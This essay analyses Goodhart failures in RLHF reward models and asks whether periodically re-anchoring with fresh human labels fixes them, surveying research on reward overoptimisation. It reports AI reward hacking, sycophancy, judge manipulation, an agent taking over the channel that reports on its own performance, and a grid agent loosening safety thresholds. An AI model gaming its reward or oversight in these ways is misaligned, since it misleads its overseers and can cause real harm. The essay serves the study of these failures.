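# Which kinds of Goodhart failure human re-anchoring can and cannot fix

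## Four ways a proxy fails, and what re-anchoring changes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. Machine learning has a similar problem because nobody can write down in full what people want from a language model. Developers instead train the model to maximise a score they can compute, and after a while the score goes up without the model getting better.

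Developers can respond by re-anchoring, which means periodically collecting fresh human judgements of what the system now does and using them to correct the score. How much this helps depends a good deal on how the score has failed.

### Goal, proxy and pressure

The goal, G, is what people want from the system, but nobody can measure it directly. The proxy, M, is the measurable score that training maximises instead.

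In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for language models, the proxy is a reward model: a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the network so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in score into a probability. If R is the score, the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

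$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that A wins about 88% of the time.

The model under training is the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training uses a reward model instead of asking people directly because it draws far more responses than anyone could pay people to read in real time.

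Optimisation pressure means how hard the training process pushes on the proxy. The simplest case is best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. N = 1 applies no pressure, and N = 1,000 applies quite a lot. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and its pressure is usually measured by KL divergence, which is how far, in nats, the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The formula log N − (N − 1)/N converts best-of-N to the same unit, giving about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

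Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the small models and tracked the score from the large one (the gold reward). The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. The hacking gap is the proxy score minus the gold reward on the outputs that optimisation selects.

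They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so KL is only useful for comparing optimisation pressure within a single method.

### The re-anchoring loop

A reward model fitted once goes stale for a fairly mundane reason. Its training data came from the starting model, whose responses were mostly mediocre, and so its scores are least reliable for the very good responses that optimisation goes looking for. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the usual remedy, iterated RLHF, as effective but expensive and slow. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it out as an algorithm, which in plain words goes like this:

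1. Take the current policy (in the first round, the starting model) and sample two responses to each prompt.
2. Ask labellers which of the two they prefer. These are on-policy labels, because they concern what the policy produces now.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the old ones, and fit a reward model to the result.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it began.
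5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

The decision that matters most for measurement is where the policy starts in step 4. If developers reset it to the starting model each round, the optimization pressure starts again from zero. If they continue from the last policy, the distance from the starting model accumulates, and round four takes place much further from it than round one. Wolf and colleagues tried both over four rounds, with fresh labels on 1,000 instructions per round, again using a large reward model in place of people.

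*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how many labels a given amount of optimization pressure needs when the labels are collected in one go. The achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the KL budget exceeds that logarithm, extra pressure adds no gain and risks doing harm, so doubling the useful KL budget means roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The formula fitted the paper's experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model of 70 billion parameters. But the theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs to compare without any information about their quality. Re-anchoring deliberately breaks that assumption by sampling from a policy that earlier labels have already improved, so the law is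 best read as the baseline that re-anchoring has to beat.

### Four kinds of failure

In the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then defined each more formally and divided extremal failure into two subtypes and causal failure into three. An example from basketball can illustrate all four mechanisms. A coach wants good players, which is the goal, but can judge them only by height, which is the proxy.

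Regressional failure comes from noise. The proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. In Garrabrant's basketball example, the best player in the world is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Height still helps, so the taller recruit is the better bet, but the coach gets less ability than the height suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

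Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In a simple model, the goal G equals M + x while the proxy M stays below some threshold, and M + y above it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A basketball coach could have studied the heights of ordinary players for years with perfect accuracy without learning that such extreme height can make walking difficult.

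Causal failure occurs only when someone acts on the proxy instead of just selecting by it. The proxy M and the goal G are correlated because G causes M or because something else causes both, so raising M by another route leaves G unchanged. In Garrabrant's example, height is the goal, and a person takes up basketball in order to grow taller. If height is the proxy instead, a coach could put the whole team in platform shoes, which would raise their measured height without making anyone play better. Garrabrant's test for this kind of failure is whether it disappears when the coach only picks people who are already tall and returns when he starts making people taller.

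Adversarial failure involves a second agent with its own aims. The proxy is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is the part of the proxy unrelated to it, and the other agent makes X large in the cases that serve its aims. Selecting for high M then also selects for high X, and so for what the other agent wants. For example, aspiring professional players lie about their height. Lying and platform shoes both raise M without changing G, but platform shoes stay the same when the coach changes how he measures height, while a player who lies may find a new trick once the coach buys a tape measure.

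Gao and colleagues applied the four kinds of Goodhart failure to reward models, using answer length as their main example. Extremal failure occurs if longer answers were always better in the training data and the reward model extrapolates that pattern to lengths where it no longer holds. If length went with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers without adding information, which is causal failure. Noise in the features the reward model uses causes regressional failure. They did not expect to see adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might break down for models capable of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of the judge as one of its four main classes of reward hacking.

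### Tracking error and anchor error

So far "the goal" and "what the labellers say" have passed for the same thing, and they aren't. Write H, the human anchor, for the human judgements to which developers fit the proxy. Then for any single output

$$G - M = (G - H) + (H - M).$$

The equation holds trivially, since H cancels, but its two brackets separate two errors. H − M is the tracking error, the gap between people's judgments and the reward model that is supposed to imitate them. G − H is the anchor error, the gap between what people want and how they judge. Collecting new labels and refitting the reward model changes M, but not what the output is really worth (G) or how a labeller would rate it (H). Re-anchoring can therefore shrink the tracking error but not the anchor error.

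In an invented example, a response sounds authoritative but contains a mistake. It is worth 4 to the person who asked, but a hurried labeller gives it 6 and the reward model gives it 9. The total error is −5, of which −2 is anchor error (4 − 6) and −3 is tracking error (6 − 9). Refitting the reward model perfectly to the labels lowers its score to 6. The anchor error remains after every later round because the new labels contain the same error.

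The two errors can also cancel, so fitting the reward model more closely to the labellers can move it further from the goal. If the reward model had started at 4.5, nearly right by accident, the same perfect refit would have moved it up to 6 and increased the total error from half a point to two points.

And optimisation can enlarge the anchor error without any labeller changing their mind. The identity holds output by output, but training changes which outputs appear. Once a reward model tracks people well, pressure on it amounts to pressure on human approval, and that favours the responses people overrate along with the ones they rate correctly. The average anchor error on the policy's outputs then grows. (A refit might also happen to steer the policy away from overrated responses. Nothing in the fitting procedure aims at that, though.)

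Gao and colleagues name the anchor error as the main limitation of their own work, and point to a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels express no settled preference, because people asked for a rating will give one whether or not they hold a view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that H depends heavily on whose answers count, even before any optimisation, though it does not measure G − H, since nobody had G to compare with. Consistency checks also miss some errors, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly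 reliable to a developer who meant something else. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that plain differences in quality between two responses probably produce sound labels, so the anchor error should be worst on contested and value-laden questions.

Most formal treatments have only one gap. Wang and colleagues, for instance, define a "proxy gap" as true objective minus proxy reward, which is G − M without the split into anchor error and tracking error. That works for describing reward hacking, but it doesn't show which part of the gap fresh labels can reduce. The two parts are even harder to distinguish in experiments where a gold reward model both supplies the labels and serves as the truth. H then equals G by construction, apart from any random label noise the experimenters add, so there is no systematic anchor error to find. A successful result in such a set-up shows only that re-anchoring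 can reduce tracking error.

### Four possible verdicts

Wolf and colleagues ask whether iterated RLHF resolves overoptimisation, delays it, or keeps bringing it back in new forms. On a plot of the size of the hacking gap against optimisation pressure, re-anchoring can have four effects on a given kind of failure.

- It *reduces* the failure if the gap falls after a refit and stays lower when pressure is equal.
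- It *delays* the failure if the gap falls and then returns as pressure grows.
- It *leaves the failure untouched* if the gap does not respond to fresh labels.
- It *worsens* the failure if fresh labels enlarge the gap.

A measurement at one level of pressure cannot distinguish a reduction from a delay. That takes measurements at several levels, and even those may not settle it. If the gap is lower at every fixed pressure but keeps rising as pressure increases, a developer who stops at 10 nats will see a reduction, while one who keeps going will see a delay. Any verdict therefore has to include the range of pressure it covers.

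Other things can spoil the comparison. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so each refit may shift the scale; Gao and colleagues recentred theirs so that the starting policy always averaged zero. More labels help even when they are not fresh, so the fair control for a re-anchored model is one trained on the same number of additional labels for old outputs. A test for anchor error also needs a gold reward that comes from somewhere other than the labellers, such as slow expert review or a check against known facts, because otherwise it cannot detect the error.

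*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on models for legal reasoning, offers two ways to monitor the gap during training. One is a rolling correlation between proxy and true reward, which stays near 1 while the two move together and drifts towards 0 or below when they stop. The other, the regret gap, is the gain in proxy reward since the start minus α times the gain in true reward, where α is how much proxy reward rose per unit of true reward over the first tenth of training. They catch different problems. A proxy that overstates every response by the same amount has a wide hacking gap but a perfect correlation, and is harmless for choosing between responses. The regret gap relies on the assumption that proxy and true reward move together in the first tenth of training, so if the proxy is already off by then, the error becomes part of α.

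### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, makes the fullest set of complaints about the taxonomy. One is that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average all the way up, then height remains exactly as imperfect a measure as it was before. This seems right as a point about what the term means, and Garrabrant himself calls regressional failure by far the most benign of the four. The category is still useful for judging re-anchoring, because we need to know how large a gap between proxy and goal would remain if the other three kinds of failure were absent.

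The post also criticizes the adversarial kind as very broad. It covers both executives who inflate an earnings report to collect a bonus and an AI agent that takes control of the channel reporting on its own performance. It is also the only kind defined by who is involved. The others have statistical definitions (causal failure perhaps less cleanly), so there is no easy way to show that the four kinds are exclusive or that they cover everything. The post's author more or less accepts this limitation. In the comments, Manheim conceded that the adversarial kind was less clear than the rest. He sees every failure with several agents as fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

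Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes rebuilding the scheme. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram: which variables affect which, the shape of the effect, or the randomness. Extremal failure is then a mistake about shape, and adversarial failure is just one way the world can differ between learning and acting.

Real cases also mix the kinds, as Manheim and Garrabrant note. An adversary can exploit a proxy most easily at the extremes, because a few strange situations are easier to rig than many ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues also expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their curves, so we can't identify the kind of failure from a measured gap alone.

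All of this is fair, but Garrabrant's division is still the most useful one available for this purpose. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets it as separating benign drift from optimisation that seeks out the gap, a difference that matters a great deal when deciding whether to pay for another round of labels. The rival schemes sort failures by what the designer misunderstood or, in the case of Wang and colleagues, by which part of the system the policy exploits. Neither approach covers what a new batch of labels would do. Mateusz's post excludes situations where learning continues after the first intervention, and re-anchoring is one of those. Garrabrant's kinds differ in how they relate to new labels. Noise gets into every finite batch, labels can cover unfamiliar territory, a broken causal link may show up in them only after the break, and an adversary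 can react to them.

Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold reward under reinforcement learning has one term that they associate with regressional failure and another that they attribute mostly to extremal failure. Assuming that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, they calculated that iteration should leave the first term unchanged and weaken the second.

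## The case that regular re-anchoring is enough

The optimistic view of re-anchoring is that a reward model only has to be right about the outputs a system can reach before developers replace the model, which could be as soon as next week. If they never replaced it, it would have to be right about every output the system might ever produce, and nobody knows how to build such a model.

Recent theory about fixed objectives makes regular re-anchoring more attractive. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that optimises a single reward function over outcomes and never receives another. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind ends in catastrophe unless the designer has put an enormous amount of information about human preferences into the function. Roughly, the designer has to describe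 a safe outcome and then a long list of fallbacks, because any particular outcome will probably be unattainable. For a coding agent, they guess that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might have millions or billions of entries.

Most of that difficulty comes from having to cover everything in advance, and a designer who can look at what the agent did has much less to describe. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can typically patch any single failure once they have found it, and name online learning of human preferences as a candidate remedy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one possible patch. The method keeps the original reward function and adds a correction term learned from human comparisons. Training keeps the correction near zero wherever the original function agreed with people. Where the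 function ranked two behaviours wrongly, training mostly lowers the score of the one people rejected.

### Why a fixed proxy fails

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the clearest formal argument for re-anchoring. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person cannot act on the world herself, so she gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes, and the robot raises that proxy as far as the constraint allows.

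Under Theorem 1, if the state settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher proxy score, so the state would not have settled.

Ending at the floor may be acceptable, but Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, however low, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Choosing the J attributes more carefully or using a different optimiser doesn't prevent this. Without the compactness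 condition, at least some proxies avoid it.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes, which are ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The squares of the four can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the page. The designers put only A and B into the proxy.

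Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the floors are zero, and the robot raises A and B equally while C and D fall equally. The last two columns of the table show each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility the person gains per unit of resource spent on it. Formally, sensitivity is ∂U/∂s divided by ∂C/∂s, which here equals 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's value.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | Utility | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D |
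|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | no upper limit |

For the first half of the robot's path, increasing the proxy also increases utility. After that, the robot keeps making the same trade even though it now lowers utility. By (7, 7, 1, 1) utility is back to its starting level, and in the last stretch it falls by nearly two more points while the proxy rises by only 0.14.

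The loss here is limited because the floors are at zero. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 requires attributes that can fall a very long way and keep freeing resources as they fall. With a sum of squares, lowering an attribute stops freeing resources below zero, so the example shows overoptimisation but not unlimited loss.

### What changing the proxy guarantees

Later in the paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person intervene. At regular intervals of length δ, she sees the state and sends a new proxy, leaves the old one in place, or switches the robot off.

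On its own, this doesn't help if the human plans for the worst case. At any moment, the robot could raise its proxy by gaining a little ad revenue while destroying content diversity. The best result she can guarantee against such a robot is zero gain, by switching it off immediately.

So the paper also assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning it may still reduce attributes the proxy omits, but only to increase ones it includes. At each intervention, the person finds the J attributes with the highest sensitivity and sets the proxy equal to her true utility, with all other attributes held at their present values. By Theorem 3, within some neighbourhood of the current state, every state the robot can efficiently reach that scores higher on the proxy also has higher true utility. This is because the robot moves resources from attributes where they add little utility to attributes where they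 add more. Curvature eventually outweighs this gain, but its effect grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows linearly, so short enough steps still increase true utility.

The guarantee over many intervals depends on all of the following:

- The person sees every attribute, including those she leaves out of the proxy, and knows what each is worth to her at the margin and what it costs in resources. She doesn't need to know her utility for distant states.
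- The mentioned attributes have strictly higher sensitivities than the rest. She may mention fewer than J if that helps, so the guarantee lapses only when the top J + 1 are all tied.
- The robot is efficient, adopts each new proxy, obeys the off signal and does nothing to hinder her from changing the proxy.
- The robot moves slowly enough, and she intervenes often enough, that it cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between interventions. If its speed stays below ε, a ball of radius ε × δ around the current state has to fit inside that neighbourhood.
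- Utility is concave and the constraint convex, both are smooth (twice continuously differentiable), and the compactness condition from Theorem 2 still holds.

In the recommendation example, the person starts with A + B because their sensitivity is by far the higher. She checks at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) and at (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83), where utility is 19.7, and keeps the proxy both times. If her next check comes a little late, at (5.5, 5.5, 4.44, 4.44), utility is 19.9, slightly past its peak, and C and D now have the higher sensitivity (0.11 against 0.09). She switches the proxy to C + D, and the robot moves back towards (5, 5, 5, 5). Utility stays close to 20 even though neither proxy matched what she wanted, whereas keeping A + B would have lowered it to 14.1. If she had waited until after (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), though, she would have been worse off than at the previous check.

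This result is the strongest support for the optimistic view. The person ends up better off without ever writing down her full utility function. As long as the conditions hold, re-anchoring prevents the failure rather than just delaying it.

However, this result covers only the direction of change, and the robot can stall short of the best state. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), utility is 19.2 and three attributes have the same sensitivity, but the proxy can include only two. If she rewards A and B, the robot might increase them by reducing C instead of D, and she would gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that she can reach the optimum if the robot also keeps every attribute outside the proxy fixed. She then puts the most and least sensitive attributes, here A and D, into the proxy, so the robot can only trade one against the other. They concede that building a robot that leaves a large and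 unknown set of attributes unchanged is itself a hard problem.

The example is also awkward because the remedy requires somebody to notice when community well-being has become too scarce and then reward it, yet the designers left it out of the proxy because it is extremely hard to measure. A person who can notice the scarcity but can't score it could still use the off switch at that point and keep what she has gained.

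### The early experiments

Nobody has run that procedure on a real recommendation system, but several early experiments compared a proxy that people kept correcting with one they didn't. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent began by imitating an expert's recorded play. Then an annotator compared pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The agent trained against the reward model while new comparisons kept arriving. The fullest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start.

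To see what happened without continuing labels, Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although training ought to have been easier with a reward model that had already learned from every comparison. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward shot up while the true score collapsed. They found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With online training, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play, though the online runs did have temporary drops, especially when the labels were noisy.

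The comparison is fair in an important respect, since the frozen model had learned from just as many labels, although none of them covered the new agent's own exploits. But in most of these runs the annotator was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so those runs could not reveal any anchor error.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, studied the question in a language model with human labellers. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages in a given style (cheerful or vividly descriptive) and to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs. In the online runs, the team trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning began, then retrained it 19 times on a growing set of labels, many of them for the current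 policy's outputs. In the offline runs, all the labels were for the original model's outputs.

For style, fresh data made no visible difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models split the labellers' votes 50 to 50 on cheerfulness and 52 to 48 on descriptiveness. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, labellers preferred the online model's version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%.) Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary a lot and that a gap they measured between online and offline summaries with an automatic score might be largely noise. The human votes look noisy too, because on Reddit posts the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that style needed no fresh labels because it needs so few labels in total, which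 fits the general argument that re-anchoring can only help where the old labels are no longer a good guide to the new outputs.

By 2022 re-anchoring had become routine enough to run on a schedule. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes updating reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest models and chose between pairs of responses, and the team added those choices to the older data. The reason for these updates came from an experiment in which the team split its data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of them. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for optimisation gave higher scores than the other. The team attributed this to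 a shortage of labels on high-scoring responses.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, but it had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings. So Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness, training two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy used only the original dataset. The other used equal parts of the original dataset, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is strong evidence that replacing some of the original labels with the same number of labels on improved responses produces a better policy. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of re-anchoring, because the responses picked by the early reward model were also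 improved. Even after the updates, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies didn't match what the reward models predicted.

Some of the benefit may not require new labels. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old comparisons towards responses that the current policy would be likely to produce, and refits the reward model after every k policy updates. This clearly beat standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But the method can only use responses that have already been labelled, so a person still has to look at any exploit that never appeared in the old data. Unlike Wolf and colleagues, whose measurements belong with extremal failure, none of these papers tracked the hacking gap over successive rounds.

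### What the view takes for granted

The largest assumption is that the anchor is accurate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person knows her own marginal utilities exactly, so the anchor error, the gap between her judgement and her goal, is zero. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced their labelling program with human contractors, results were clearly worse in three games, partly because the contractors rewarded play that looked like promising exploration, which trapped the agent in pointless repetition.

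In the summarisation experiment, the online model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they think some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The online set-up made this harder to catch, because bad labels could enter training before anyone had identified the labeller as careless. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, which is slower but leaves time for checking.

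Even careful human answers can correct only what the question asks about. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the more harmful of two responses, and some of their early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. The labels contained plenty of information about what to avoid but almost none about how to answer a delicate question well, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped much. All of this also assumes that the policy does not learn to influence its judges, which would be a separate problem.

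Regular re-anchoring is enough only if mistakes are also reversible. This wouldn't matter if the theorem's conditions held exactly, because no interval would end in a loss, but it matters once a check comes late or the person misjudges a sensitivity. The recommendation example assumes that she can then switch to C + D and restore community well-being with the same resources that its decline freed, which seems optimistic. Mistakes matter even less in Atari games, where an annotator can wait for an exploit to become common and the only harm is a few bad games. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and gets a better score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. A designer can patch that reward function, but a patch made after a blackout comes too late to prevent the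 harm.

Finally, corrections have to keep up with the drift. The theorem depends on the product of the robot's speed and the time between checks, so a robot that works ten times as fast needs ten times as many checks to stay within the same distance, and human attention doesn't scale like that. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty meant to keep the text natural. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished.

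## The case that re-anchoring moves the failure instead of removing it

Even if people check a system often enough and label every output accurately, re-anchoring could leave a failure about as large as before, because any evaluation covers fewer things than people care about. A system under pressure shifts its effort from what the evaluation leaves out to what it covers. A new evaluation may change what the system neglects, but on this view the system will always neglect something.

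Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make this argument formally. They object that researchers mostly treat reward hacking as a series of bugs, finding an exploit, patching the reward model and waiting for the next one. Each fix tends to bring new gaming of some quality that nobody was monitoring, which they take as a sign that the cause is structural.

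In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that agents with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results, for example, has a reason to spend less time on anything the exam leaves out. Setting a new exam every year stops her from drilling last year's questions, but she still has no reason to teach what no exam covers. Wang and Huang present their main result as an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's. They claim to add prediction, since a developer can inspect a reward model in a way that an employer can rarely inspect a pay scheme.

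### Effort follows the measure

Wang and Huang's paper is a preprint without experiments, and its conclusions follow from its assumptions, so the assumptions deserve a close look. Their first result needs four axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
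- The agent has a limited budget of effort, such as the computation it can spend on a response.

They then assume that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. If people value quality *i* at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$, the agent's own weight on it is

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

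Here λ (0 < λ < 1) is how much the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on goals it has internalised from people. A developer could estimate λ by comparing what the agent does with and without an evaluation.

Under Proposition 1, no unevaluated quality gets more effort than it would under the best possible split, and the total value falls short of the best. Wang and Huang define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, as the agent's weight on a quality divided by that quality's true value. The index equals 1 − λ for every unevaluated quality and is higher for every evaluated one, because evaluation adds a positive reward. If the index were the same for all qualities, the agent would split its effort as people want. Because it is lowest for the unevaluated qualities, they lose effort to the evaluated ones. Only one split is best, so any other split produces less value.

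The proof requires only that the evaluation omits some quality and that the agent gives any weight to the evaluation. Both can be true after every refit, so the proof can apply no matter how recent the evaluation is.

Wang and Huang hope that developers will compute the index before releasing a model. Developers would take the reward weights from the reward model's gradients and the true values from experts or user studies. For example, if labellers struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy. The index then predicts sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

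### A case with two qualities

In one example, people value two qualities, each with a true weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort that goes into it, and the agent has one unit of effort. The evaluation covers only the first quality, with a reward weight of 1, and supplies half of the agent's motivation (λ = 0.5).

The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. Because value is the square root of effort, the agent maximizes its own objective by making effort proportional to the square of the weight, so effort splits 1 to 0.25, or 0.8 to 0.2. The total value is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342. An even split would give 2 × √0.5 = 1.414, so the incomplete evaluation reduces total value by about 5%.

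Now suppose the developer re-anchors every round and switches the evaluated quality each time, so that each quality's effort alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. This moves the failure from one quality to the other without making it smaller. The neglect disappears from the two-round average, where each quality gets half the effort, but every round still yields 1.342. Because returns diminish, the favoured quality gains only 0.19 more than under an equal split, while the neglected one loses 0.26.

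The same case shows that Wang and Huang are wrong to claim that an evaluated quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. If the reward weight here were 0.9 instead of 1, the index would be 0.95, yet the evaluated quality would still get 0.78 of the effort instead of the ideal 0.5. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. The index can still rank qualities by how badly the evaluation distorts them, but 1 is not the threshold between too much effort and too little.

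### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A fifth axiom says that an agent with T tools has at least

$$T + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

dimensions of quality, where *a* is the share of tool pairs that interact. The agent can use each tool well or badly, and it can also combine two tools well or badly. Proposition 2 states that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero.

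Suppose every pair interacts and the developer can evaluate five qualities per tool. With 10 tools, the evaluation covers 50 of 55 qualities. With 100 tools, it covers 500 of 5,050, or about 10%. Wang and Huang expect this to be normal, because each new tool takes about the same work to connect as the last but more work to test against all the existing tools.

They also predict a "Red Queen effect", in which developers keep fixing old gaps while new tools open others. As an example of such fixes, they describe a practice at Anthropic of recording each agent failure in an instruction file and later feeding those corrections into training. This lowers λ for the qualities the corrections cover, but not for qualities the next tool introduces.

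The axioms do imply that coverage shrinks, but Wang and Huang's conclusion that hacking therefore gets worse without bound doesn't follow. Proposition 1 shows that incomplete coverage always causes some loss, but not that less coverage causes more loss. The table extends the square-root case to more qualities, with only one evaluated and λ still at 0.5.

| Number of qualities | Share evaluated | Value lost if the reward weight stays at 1 | Value lost if the reward weight equals the number of qualities |
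|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

With a fixed reward weight, the loss shrinks as coverage falls, because the one favoured quality becomes a small part of the whole and the agent treats all the others evenly. If the reward on that quality grows with the number of qualities, the loss becomes very large. So the damage depends on how strongly training rewards the covered qualities, which Proposition 2 does not specify. It would help to give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation omits, an experiment that Wang and Huang suggest but have not run.

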